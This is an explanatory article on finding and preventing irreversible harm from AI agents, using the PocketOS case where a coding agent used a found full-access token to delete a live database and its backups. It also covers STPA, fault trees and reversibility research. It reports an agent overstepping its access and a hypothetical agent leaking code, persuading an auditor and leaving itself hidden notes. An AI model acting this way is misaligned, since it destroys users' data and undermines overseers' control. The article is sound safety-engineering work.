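# Preventing irreversible harm in AI deployment: finding catastrophic failures and making them structurally impossible

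## What counts as irreversible harm in an AI deployment

Irreversible harm is harm that no available action can undo soon enough, and at a low enough cost, to matter to the people harmed. Examples include a death, the disclosure of a secret, and the deletion of an archive that has no copy. Such harm has become a practical concern for AI because companies now connect language models to their files, databases, cloud accounts and email. A connected model can delete an archive directly, while a model that only answers questions can mislead a reader, who still has to act on the answer.

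To prevent irreversible harm, analysts first identify which irreversible harms a system could cause in its deployment context, meaning its task, users, tools, credentials, data and connected systems. Engineers then try to build the system so that those harms cannot happen or, failing that, happen rarely. Much of the method comes from computer security and from safety engineering, which developed through work on aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors.

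### Agents and what they act with

An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a short instruction in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as "delete file" and the file's name. Ordinary software outside the model reads the call, performs the action and returns the result, and the model then writes its next call. A single task can take hundreds of these rounds.

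Many tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to another computer that the caller has permission. The receiving computer typically checks that the credential is valid but cannot check why someone is using it. A sandbox is a closed-off environment, often a temporary copy of a computer, where programs can run without reaching anything outside. If an agent deletes every file in a sandbox, the owner only has to restart it, provided that the sandbox really is closed and everything in it was also stored elsewhere. A backup is a copy of data that someone keeps apart from the original to restore it later, and how well it protects the data depends greatly on how separate the two are.

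All of these except a working sandbox played a part in an accident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the firm's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live customer database and its backups with one call to Railway, the firm's cloud provider. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the service, when it hit a credential mismatch. Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that the agent then found another token on the user's machine, one with access to everything in the customer's account, and used it to order the deletion. Railway's servers treated the request like any other valid one. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live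 data, so the call deleted them too. Jacobs (2026) reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the whole event took nine seconds.

### Harm, hazard and failure scenario

A harm is damage to something people value, such as money, data, privacy, health or life. It is useful for analysts to record each harm as a loss, stating what is lost and who loses it. At PocketOS, the car rental firms lost their reservations and customer records.

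A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some foreseeable conditions. At PocketOS, the hazard was that a token with full access was stored on a machine where an agent worked, and the backups were on the same volume as the original data. A system can stay in a hazardous state for months without a loss.

A failure scenario is a sequence of events that leads from normal operation to a stated loss. Here, the agent encountered a mismatched credential, searched for another token, and made the deletion call that erased the backups. Distinguishing scenarios from hazards is useful because one hazard can be part of many scenarios. Moving the backups elsewhere would have prevented this loss even if nobody had foreseen that a credential mismatch could trigger it. It would also have protected the backups from a careless employee or a thief with the token.

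### What makes a harm irreversible

The PocketOS deletion looked permanent for a few days but turned out to be reversible, so it is a good case for examining what makes harm count as irreversible.

Whether harm is irreversible depends first on who can restore the earlier state. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had no way to restore his company's database after an AI agent deleted it. Railway initially indicated that it couldn't either, but by 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer sets up its own, as Abdelwahab explained, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the interface. Customers would be unwise to count on such a recovery. When another Railway customer asked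 for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion by the same command was immediate and permanent. For planning, a restore that only another company's staff can perform is less useful than one the owner can perform and has practised.

Harm can also be irreversible because recovery comes too late. *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds* (Kamel, 2026) put the outage at about 30 hours. Live Science reported that during that time some rental firms could not find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars. Restoring the data later could not help those customers when they needed it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season and with it months of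 work. If the raw footage survived, editors could cut the season again, but probably not in the weeks that remained, so the studio could reverse the loss only if it could delay the release.

Whether harm is reversible also depends on how much work it takes to restore what was lost. Jacobs reported that before the recovery, PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, and Crane spent hours with his customers rebuilding later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Rebuilding fifty bookings this way takes an afternoon, but rebuilding five million is infeasible, even though each booking is just as recoverable in principle. Compensation is different from restoration. A rental firm that gives a stranded customer a voucher offsets the harm but does not undo the missed trip.

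Finally, whether a harm can be reversed depends on who saw or acted on the changed state. A company can recall an unopened email if its mail system allows it, but it can't remove what a recipient learned by reading the message. Similarly, restoring a missing booking doesn't change the fact that a traveller found no booking and bought a train ticket. Access, time and money can partly substitute for one another (a firm can pay specialists to recover a disk sooner), but none of them can change what other people already know or have done. The harm from what people learn or do also tends to grow for as long as the wrong state lasts.

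These dependencies make it risky to call an action irreversible based on its name alone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, sent communications and deleted or overwritten data as irreversible. That list is a sensible default for a designer who knows nothing else about the system, but it covers deletions like the one at PocketOS, where the data was recovered.

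The same caution applies to the best available figure for how often agents do irreversible things. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made with Anthropic's models, and used Claude to classify them. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call in isolation, and a single call rarely shows whether another copy of the data exists. The figure could therefore be too high, if a provider held copies of data that agents deleted, or too low, if harmless-looking file edits overwrote the only originals. It also covers only one model provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where tools make most edits easy to undo. Grading actions by how far someone can undo them requires more than a yes-or-no label, and more information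 about the system than the call contains.

### Catastrophic harm is a separate matter

Catastrophic harm is harm so large that the affected organisation, population or society cannot absorb it. It may or may not be reversible. Partnership on AI similarly treats the stakes of an agent's actions and their reversibility as separate factors. Four examples show why severity and reversibility need to be judged separately.

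- **A private email goes to the wrong person.** Nobody can make the recipient unread it, so the harm is irreversible. In the ordinary case the sender apologises and everyone carries on, so it is not catastrophic.
- **A business service is down for a day.** Engineers bring it back and the business absorbs the lost sales. The harm is neither irreversible, apart from those sales, nor catastrophic.
- **An agent destroys the only copy of a clinic's medical records.** Doctors can examine the patients again, but they cannot repeat last year's blood test. The harm is irreversible. Its size depends on how much has gone: a clinic can survive the loss of one patient's old file and may have to close if it loses everyone's.
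- **An event kills hundreds of people.** This is both irreversible and catastrophic.

The remaining combination, catastrophic and reversible, is less familiar. If the outage spread from one business to every card payment in a country, a society would struggle to absorb the harm, even though engineers might restore the payment system the next morning. The outage would also cause some smaller irreversible harms, for example if somebody could not buy a medicine. Large events are usually mixtures like this, so an analyst has to judge each part separately. The analyst has to check both size and reversibility, because looking only for huge losses would miss the misdirected email, and looking only for irreversible losses would put every sent message on the same list as a mass-casualty event.

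How large is too large? Two American states have answered with numbers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, and a legislation database holds its text as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under section 22757.11(c), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of these outcomes:

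- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model did one of three things. It gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evaded the control of its developer or user. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by the model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

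New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds, the same three kinds of conduct and the same exclusions, as New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) shows. The version that legislators passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. An amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026 replaced that text, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also excludes lost equity value from property damage, so a fall in a company's share price does not count, however large it is. Such thresholds are political settlements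 about where special duties begin, and New York's casualty threshold fell by about half in under a year with no change in what an AI system can do to people.

Neither definition depends on whether the harm can be reversed. A theft of $1.1 billion that the police recover within a week would seem to qualify, while the destruction of a hospital's only records would not if nobody was seriously injured and the property loss stayed under the limit. Both laws also cover some smaller irreversible harms by requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. But these duties apply to developers of frontier models. Neither law sets a threshold for a business that merely deploys an agent, so the business has to work out for itself which losses it could not survive.

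### A running example: the booking service

An invented company with twenty employees runs a website where travellers book rooms in small guesthouses. A coding agent maintains the service by fixing faults, installing updates and looking into error reports. To let it do this work, the company has connected it to five things.

- A code repository, which keeps every earlier version of the program.
- A test database full of made-up guests.
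- The live database, with the names, telephone numbers and stays of real guests.
- A cloud account, in which the website, both databases and the nightly backups all sit. The agent's credential for this account allows it to create or delete anything there, and to run up charges.
- An email account, from which the company writes to guests and guesthouses.

The table lists losses the agent could cause. "Catastrophic" here means the company could not absorb the loss. None of these losses comes near the thresholds in the two state laws.

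| Possible loss | Irreversible? | Catastrophic for the company? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update takes the website offline for a day | No: staff reinstall the earlier version | No |
| The agent deletes the test database | No: staff make up new guests | No |
| The agent deletes the live database, and last night's backup survives | Only for bookings made since the backup | No |
| The agent deletes the live database and every backup | Yes, unless the cloud provider has its own copy | Yes |
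| The agent emails one guest's booking to a stranger | Yes, once the stranger has read it | No |
| The agent sends the whole guest list to outsiders | Yes | Probably: guesthouses may leave and guests may sue |
| The agent starts thousands of servers, and the bill exceeds the company's cash | No, if the provider cancels the bill | Yes, if the bill stands |

Two of these losses are both irreversible and catastrophic: deleting the live database along with every backup, and disclosing the guest list. This evening, the company could make the deletion recoverable by storing a copy of the database somewhere the agent's credential doesn't give it access. The company has to prevent the disclosure, because outsiders would still have the guest list even if the company kept a copy.

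## How analysts find the irreversible harms of a deployment

Like the booking company's table, the methods below mostly start with the losses and work back to whatever could cause them. An analyst could instead start by listing the ways a language model goes wrong, such as misreading an instruction, inventing a fact or obeying a command that a stranger has hidden in an email, and then work out what damage each fault might do.

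Nobody can list every fault. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that a model may have a dangerous capability that testers fail to bring out. Testing therefore sets only a lower limit on what a model can do. The list of losses is shorter, and the people who would suffer them can name most of them without knowing how a model works.

The other reason is that a loss can happen without a fault in any component. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to cut the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the landing legs. Unfolding the legs also set off these sensors. This was normal, but the software's requirements did not mention it, so the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. An engineer checking each part separately would have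 found that the sensors and the software worked as specified. In the PocketOS deletion, Railway's servers also worked as specified.

A list of known model faults becomes useful late in the analysis, once the analyst knows which commands matter and wants to know why an agent might send one of them.

### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method taught in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines send commands to the things below them, and losses follow when those commands don't keep the system within safe limits. The example below applies the method's four steps to one command at the booking service, "delete a storage volume". A storage volume is a virtual disk rented by a customer from a cloud provider.

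In the first step, the company writes down its losses without naming a component or a cause. This example uses two from the earlier table: the company loses its bookings for good (L-1), and outsiders obtain guests' data (L-2). The company then writes down the hazards, which in STPA must be states the designers can control. The booking company can't control whether its cloud provider keeps a copy of a deleted disk, but it can control which copies it keeps itself. So the first hazard (H-1) is that staff have no copy of the live bookings that they can restore. The second (H-2) is that the service holds guest data it no longer needs. Leveson and Thomas advise stopping at about seven to ten hazards, since reviewers find it hard to spot what is missing from a longer list.

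Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as that staff must always have a copy of the live bookings that they can restore. They add another constraint in case the first one fails. If the last backup disappears while the live database is still running, somebody must find out and make a new one before anything else changes.

In the second step, analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. At the booking service, the manager is at the top and gives the agent its tasks. The agent sends commands to the cloud provider's servers, which create, copy and delete volumes. Staff can send the same commands through the provider's web dashboard. Information comes back up the same routes. The servers return a list of volumes or an error message, and the agent reports to the manager when it finishes. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a "process model", its picture of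 the thing it controls, and that picture can be wrong. An arrow in the diagram means only that a route for commands exists, not that anyone obeys them.

Even this rough drawing shows weaknesses. The manager hears about a deletion only after it has happened. The agent sees only each volume's identifier and size, with no indication that one of them holds the live bookings. Suppose also that the company put its nightly backups on that volume, the provider's default location.

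In the third step, the analyst checks every command on the drawing for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways a command can be unsafe.

| Type | "Delete a storage volume" at the booking service | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not send the command | The agent leaves an old volume of guest records in place after the company has promised to erase them | H-2 |
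| The controller sends the command | The agent deletes a volume while it holds the live bookings and their only backups | H-1 |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | While moving the database to a new volume, the agent deletes the old one before the copying has finished | H-1 |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because a deletion is a single command with no duration; it would apply to copying a backup, which the agent could break off halfway | – |

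Each entry has to state the circumstances that make the action harmful. "The agent deletes a volume" is useless as an entry because deleting volumes is part of the agent's job, and a rule against it would only stop that work. The analyst also includes entries for which a safeguard already exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may fail.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, because a controller either sends a command or doesn't, and a command that it sends can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim covers only the types, and analysts still have to think of the circumstances themselves. The third row is in the table only because somebody remembered that databases are sometimes moved.

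The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe command might occur. In the second row, for example, the agent may believe that the volume belongs to the test database because the two have similar names. The manager may have asked it to "clear out storage we don't use", and the volume looks unused to the agent. An attacker may have written text in an error report telling the agent to delete the volume. A correct command can also have the wrong result, as when the agent asks for the deletion of a test volume and the provider's servers also delete everything attached to it. These scenarios call for different remedies, since clearer names would help with the mistaken belief about the volume but not with the attacker's instructions.

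This last step has traditionally depended most on the analyst's imagination. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, proposes a formal structure for the scenarios, partly so that newcomers don't get stuck and partly so that a reviewer can check whether any are missing.

### Fault trees and the number of mistakes a loss needs

STPA produces a long list of ways for things to go wrong, but it doesn't directly show how many of them have to happen together before the company loses its bookings. Engineers use an older tool, the fault tree, to work that out.

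A fault tree has the loss at the top. Below it the analyst writes the events that would bring it about, joined by "and" if all of them are necessary and by "or" if any one is enough, and then breaks those events down in the same way. For the booking service, three basic events are enough for a small tree:

- W: somebody or something deletes the live volume with a valid command.
- D: a faulty update garbles the live bookings.
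- F: the nightly backup has been failing and nobody has noticed.

The company loses its bookings for good if the live bookings are gone *and* no usable backup exists. The live bookings are gone if W *or* D happens. No usable backup exists if W *or* F happens. W belongs in both places because the backups are on the same volume. So the tree comes to this:

loss = (W or D) and (W or F)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four combinations: W with W, W with F, D with W, and D with F. The first is just W. The next two contain W, which is enough on its own, so they drop out. This leaves {W} and {D, F}, which are the *minimal cut sets*. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that produces the loss, but would no longer do so if any event were removed.

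The cut set {D, F} needs two things to go wrong, but {W} needs only one, so a mistake by the agent or an employee, or a thief with the password, is enough to cause the loss. When a loss is irreversible, one-event cut sets are the first thing to look for, because there is no second event before which somebody could still step in.

They also tend to account for most of the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that W has a 1% chance of happening in a year, D has a 5% chance, and the backup is out of order 10% of the time. If the events are independent, {D, F} contributes 0.5% and {W} contributes 1%, for a total of about 1.5%. Making the nightly backup perfectly reliable would therefore remove only a third of the risk.

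If the company moves the backups to a second volume in the same cloud account, and B is the deletion of that volume, the loss becomes (W or D) and (B or F). The cut sets are then {W, B}, {W, F}, {D, B} and {D, F}, each containing two events. But the agent's credential covers both volumes, so an agent that sets out to remove "unused" storage may delete one and then, a second later and for the same reason, the other. This is a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats several safeguards at once. It belongs on the tree as its own event under both branches, which gives the tree a one-event cut set again. Separate volumes protect against a mistake that affects only one of them, but protecting against an agent that works through the whole account requires a copy outside the account.

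Some safety researchers distrust fault trees for AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets them aside because they trace accidents to the failure of parts and assume an identifiable triggering event, which a slow loss of control may not have. Leveson and Thomas object to combining the events' probabilities, because this assumes that the events occur randomly, and software and people don't behave randomly. Both objections are reasonable, but neither rules out using the small tree above. Its most important event, W, is a valid command that every server executes correctly, so a tree can include more than broken parts. Its cut sets also don't depend on the probabilities. The more serious limit is that a tree only combines events that somebody has already thought of, so it makes sense to use STPA to find the events and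 the tree to see which of them can cause the loss alone.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

So far, the evidence that STPA works on AI agents comes mainly from exercises on paper. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a scenario that other researchers had described, in which an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. The agent can read and change the company's code and browse the web, and it might leak secret code. Those researchers had also sketched a safety argument for the scenario, so Mylius could compare the STPA analysis with it.

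He listed six losses and 18 hazards, and analyzed one of each: the loss of intellectual property, and the agent transmitting sensitive data to outsiders. He then chose four unsafe control actions and worked out one scenario for each. In one, staff detect an attempted theft but delay shutting the agent down because the research is urgent and the security team lacks the authority to overrule the research leadership. In another, a command to wipe the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and no check exists that would reveal the failure. In the third, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve its work. This requires both a way for the agent to communicate with the auditor and an auditor who can be persuaded, so a reviewer who looked only at the software or only at the staff would miss one of the two conditions. In the fourth, the agent leaves itself notes in files it is allowed to edit.

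Mylius concludes that STPA can bring out causes that unstructured analysis may miss, and that the safety argument would be stronger if it dealt with them. The first claim seems right, because tests of the model alone would not have revealed the security team's lack of authority. However, the study is weak as a comparison between methods. Mylius acknowledges that the earlier safety argument was a sketch that made no claim to be exhaustive, and that another systematic method might have found the same causes. He did not analyse a real system, so nobody knows which of the scenarios would occur in one. He also followed only four control actions under one hazard, which gives little indication of how much work a full analysis would take or how much it would find. A fairer test would give two teams the same deployment, with only one team trained in STPA, and count what each found.

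The practical evidence for STPA comes from outside AI safety. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if fixed earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Leveson and Thomas claim that in the many comparisons so far, STPA found every scenario that traditional methods found, plus others, at lower cost. However, both advocate the method, and Thomas co-wrote the account of the Google pilot. The pilot's estimate of preventable incidents was also made after those incidents were known.

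Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Their diagram has three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineers and the agent. The unsafe control action that stands out for irreversible harm is the safety team sending the stop command too late. This can happen even when nothing has broken, because the warning may wait in a queue or the company's rules may require a meeting first. The public documents describe monitoring with a delay of 30 minutes. A stop command after 30 minutes might still protect most of a company's code from an agent that copies it out slowly, but it can't prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

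Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge in the same study that different analysts applying STPA to the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and identify different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, whose merit is that each judgement is written down where others can dispute it. A company with one analyst therefore has reason to have a second person repeat at least the first two steps independently and compare the results.

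STPA also examines the system as designed on the day of the analysis. To look for slow decay, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. Their analysis suggested that safeguards may weaken together. Staff may grant exceptions to permissions and forget to withdraw them, or switch off alerts that have never caught anything. The number of code changes may grow while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken the safeguards, because staff make them all under the same pressure to get work done. A change of model can also open a gap overnight if the monitoring still fits the old one. The researchers had no access to a real company's records, so they could not check whether any of this happens. The booking company can still make it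 a rule to repeat the analysis whenever the agent gets a new tool, credential or model.

### Putting numbers on the scenarios

Probabilistic risk assessment extends a fault tree by estimating how likely each chain of events is and how severe its outcome would be, then adding up the results. Engineers developed it for the Apollo programme and for nuclear plants, where they use it to calculate the chance that some sequence of failures damages the reactor core. In aviation, the strictest requirement is that a catastrophic failure happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

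Analysts can't calculate the reliability of an AI agent the way engineers calculate that of a power grid, from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, and that the network may change with the next release. An agent can also find a route to its goal that no analyst has diagrammed, so the set of failure paths isn't fixed, unlike the set of valves in a reactor.

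Their adaptation replaces precise probabilities with bands. Assessors place each scenario in one band for likelihood and another for severity, each typically an order of magnitude wide, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. A workbook then combines the bands into a report card. The booking company, for example, might record that it expects the agent to delete the live volume between once in ten years and once in a hundred. This estimate is imprecise, but it is specific enough for a colleague to dispute and for the company to rank the deletion above a scenario it expects once in ten thousand years.

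The adapted method also differs from STPA in direction. Assessors trace forward to harm from the system's capabilities, its knowledge and the actions its surroundings allow, as well as tracing back from harms. This is slower, but it gives them some chance of finding a loss that nobody had listed.

Carlucci and colleagues considered quantitative modelling and rejected it for their subject, the loss of human control over a powerful system. There is no accepted way to split such an event into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and tests of whether models are inclined to do such things are immature. They also declined to rank their hazards, to avoid giving a false impression of precision. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two groups have different harms in mind. Agents have deleted live databases, and a company can roughly estimate how often this happens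 from incident reports and its own near misses. It has no comparable evidence for a catastrophe without precedent, so a band would mostly reflect the assessor's subjective impression.

Even when a failure rate is calculated for a real component, it can be far off. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A low estimated rate should therefore never be the reason for leaving a one-event cut set in place when it is easy to remove.

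### The PocketOS deletion as a test

Anyone who analyses an accident afterwards knows where to look. To test these methods fairly on the PocketOS accident, we therefore have to ask which of the relevant facts someone could have established a week before the agent's call to Railway in April 2026.

The loss of the customer database would have been on the first page of the analysis. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the post that made the accident public, Crane wrote that some of his customers cannot operate their businesses without the software. An analyst working back from that loss would next have asked where the copies were. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all backups, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. From that, an analyst who knew nothing about AI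 could have put the deletion of the volume on both branches of the fault tree, the loss of the live data and the loss of the backups, and found a one-event cut set, meaning that this event alone could cause the whole loss.

Analysts next ask who could send the command. The dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. Abdelwahab confirmed that a deletion sent directly to Railway's API, the interface that software uses, took effect immediately and could not be undone. In a diagram of the control structure, these are two arrows to the same volume, one with a delay and one without. Railway's engineers were best placed to notice the difference, but a customer could also have noticed it by trying the command on a test volume.

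The hard part of the analysis is the token. Crane had created it to add and remove internet domain names, and the agent came across it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane says nothing warned him that the token could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it had he known. Abdelwahab largely agrees, saying that Railway offered narrower tokens but didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

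A conventional STPA could well have missed the unsafe command here. An analyst who drew the control structure as people at PocketOS understood it would have drawn an arrow from the agent to the staging environment, where it was working, but none to the live volume, because nobody had given it that authority. The command would then have been missing from the table, which covers only commands on the drawing. To catch it, the analyst has to draw everything the agent could reach, which means searching the machine for credentials and finding out what each one permits, regardless of its label. The fault tree depends less on knowing what the agent can reach, because the event "somebody or something deletes the live volume with a valid command" covers the agent even if the analyst had only careless employees in mind.

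The method would have identified the trigger only in outline. The agent hit a credential mismatch and deleted a volume to get past it. It later told Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation fits the scenario of a wrong process model almost exactly, but it is weak evidence because the agent composed it after the event, and it may not match what produced the call. Two remedies follow from the cut set, and they work whatever the agent's reasons were: keeping a copy of the data elsewhere and using a token that can't delete volumes.

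Before the recovery, reports such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* described months of customer data as wiped out. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered, according to Financial Express. The claim that "all" of it was recovered comes from Railway, which has an interest in the matter, but later press reports do not contradict it.

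An analysis beforehand would thus have predicted a permanent loss. The loss turned out to be temporary, but analysts would have been right to treat it as permanent, since PocketOS could not have restored the data itself. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the deletion of backups. The cut set on the fault tree now has two events instead of one, because the data is lost only if someone deletes the volume and nobody notices for two days.

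### When listing the losses is not enough

These methods depend on analysts thinking of the harmful scenarios in advance, so they can miss the one that causes the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues use the term "unknown unknowns" for risks that assessors are neither aware of nor understand. An agent that invents its own routes to a goal will probably add to them.

Supporters of working backwards can reply that analysts need to list only the losses, which is easier than listing every cause. A defence placed close to the loss works even against causes that nobody listed. At PocketOS, backups stored away from the live volume would have been such a defence.

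The reply works less well for the booking company's other major loss, the disclosure of its guest list, because no copy can undo it. The company has to close every route through which the list could leak: an email, a request to a website, a file the agent makes public in the cloud account, a comment in the code, or a flaw in the agent's code for the booking page that a stranger later exploits. For this kind of loss, the analyst has to list causes after all, and overlooking one can be enough to let the disclosure happen.

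It also fails when the people listing the losses would not bear them. In its table, the company rates one booking sent to the wrong person as minor, which it is for the company. But if the guest has left a violent partner and the email goes to that partner, it discloses where she will sleep on Thursday. No one at the company would think of this without asking someone who had been in her position. Leveson and Thomas rightly tell analysts to begin with the stakeholders and what they value, but analysts can only consult the stakeholders they think of.

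Other losses happen gradually, so a company that lists only events will leave them out. Carlucci and colleagues describe an agent whose code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard reviewers use to judge its later work. If the agent consistently misses some kind of problem, its tests will come to miss it too. After two years, the staff may no longer understand their own system well enough to run it without the agent.

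Finally, the list of losses is short only if the agent can affect few things. The booking company knows what is in its cloud account, so it can list what could be lost there. But if the agent can also run any program and reach any website, it can harm people who have no connection to the company, and their losses are about as hard to list as the causes were.

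## How to judge whether an agent's action can be undone

An analysis like the one for the booking service lists commands that could lead to a loss. The company then needs to know which of them it could undo. A person can work this out for one command, but an agent may send hundreds in an hour, so researchers have tried to turn the judgement into a definition, a label or a score that software can apply before a command runs.

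### The definition from automated planning

Automated planning is the field of computer science that looks for sequences of actions leading from one state to another. Researchers in this field call an action reversible if some available sequence of actions restores the earlier state. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, define this precisely for STRIPS, a simple language in which a state is the set of facts true at a given moment. An action can run only if certain facts, called its preconditions, are true, and running it makes some facts true and others false.

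Two facts are enough for the booking service. L means that the live bookings exist, and C means that an up-to-date copy exists outside the agent's cloud account. The two actions are:

- **Delete** needs L and makes L false.
- **Restore** needs C and makes L true.

If L and C are both true, deleting leaves only C true, and restoring then makes L true again. This returns the system to its original state, so the deletion was reversible. If only L is true, deleting leaves neither true and the restore can't run, so the same command is irreversible.

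For this reason, Faber and colleagues define reversibility relative to a set of states, S. An action is "uniformly S-reversible" if one fixed sequence of actions, the reverse plan, restores the earlier state whenever the action is run from a state in S. Deleting the live bookings is reversible relative to the states in which C is true, but not relative to all states. A company that follows this definition would record deletion as "reversible by restoring the outside copy, while that copy exists and is up to date", rather than just "reversible", and then make sure that the condition holds.

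Finding reverse plans is hard even for a computer with a complete description of the world. Deciding whether an action has a reverse plan of limited length that works in every possible state is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In a real deployment, the bigger obstacle is that nobody has a complete description. Suppose the agent shares the guest list through a public link and then removes the link. If the description includes only whether the link exists, removing it appears to reverse the sharing completely. Adding the fact that a stranger has read the list correctly makes the sharing count as irreversible, because no action can make that fact false again.

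The definition also omits time and cost, and the analyst must decide whose actions count as available. The PocketOS deletion was reversible only if the available actions include what Railway's engineers could do.

### Agents that work it out for themselves

Earlier research on reversible behaviour mostly concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Researchers wanted such agents to avoid damage that nobody had thought to forbid. One simple method penalises the agent whenever it can no longer get back to an earlier state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest.

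Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) stand for how well the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version this is 1 if it can get there and 0 if it can't, while another version gives a lower value the more steps the journey takes. The penalty for being in state s, compared with a baseline state s′, is:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

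The sum runs over every state z, and |S| is the number of states. The formula averages each state's drop in reachability compared with the baseline, counting any gain as zero.

For example, suppose there are two archives with no copies, and an agent can delete archives but not recreate them. The three possible states are that both archives exist, only one does, or neither does. The baseline is that both exist.

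| State after the agent acts | States still within reach | Simple penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both archives exist | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One exists | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Neither exists | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The simple penalty reaches its maximum with the first deletion, but the relative reachability penalty doubles with the second, so the agent still has a reason to stop after one.

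The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, agents with the relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat it, which is irreversible. The agents left the sushi alone when the baseline was the state that would have existed if they had done nothing.

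Relative reachability has not become a practical tool for judging the actions of agents like the booking company's. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues describe as intractable for anything more complex than these small worlds. It also counts all states equally, though they suggest adding weights for the states people value. And the penalty discourages irreversible acts without blocking them, because it is only subtracted from the agent's reward, and a large enough reward outweighs it. They intended this, since some tasks require irreversible acts, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

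In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to learn from experience which actions it could undo. The agent learns two policies, one for doing the task and one for returning to the start. Before each action in the task, the software estimates how much reward the reset policy would earn afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the software blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. When the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the estimated probability of getting back.

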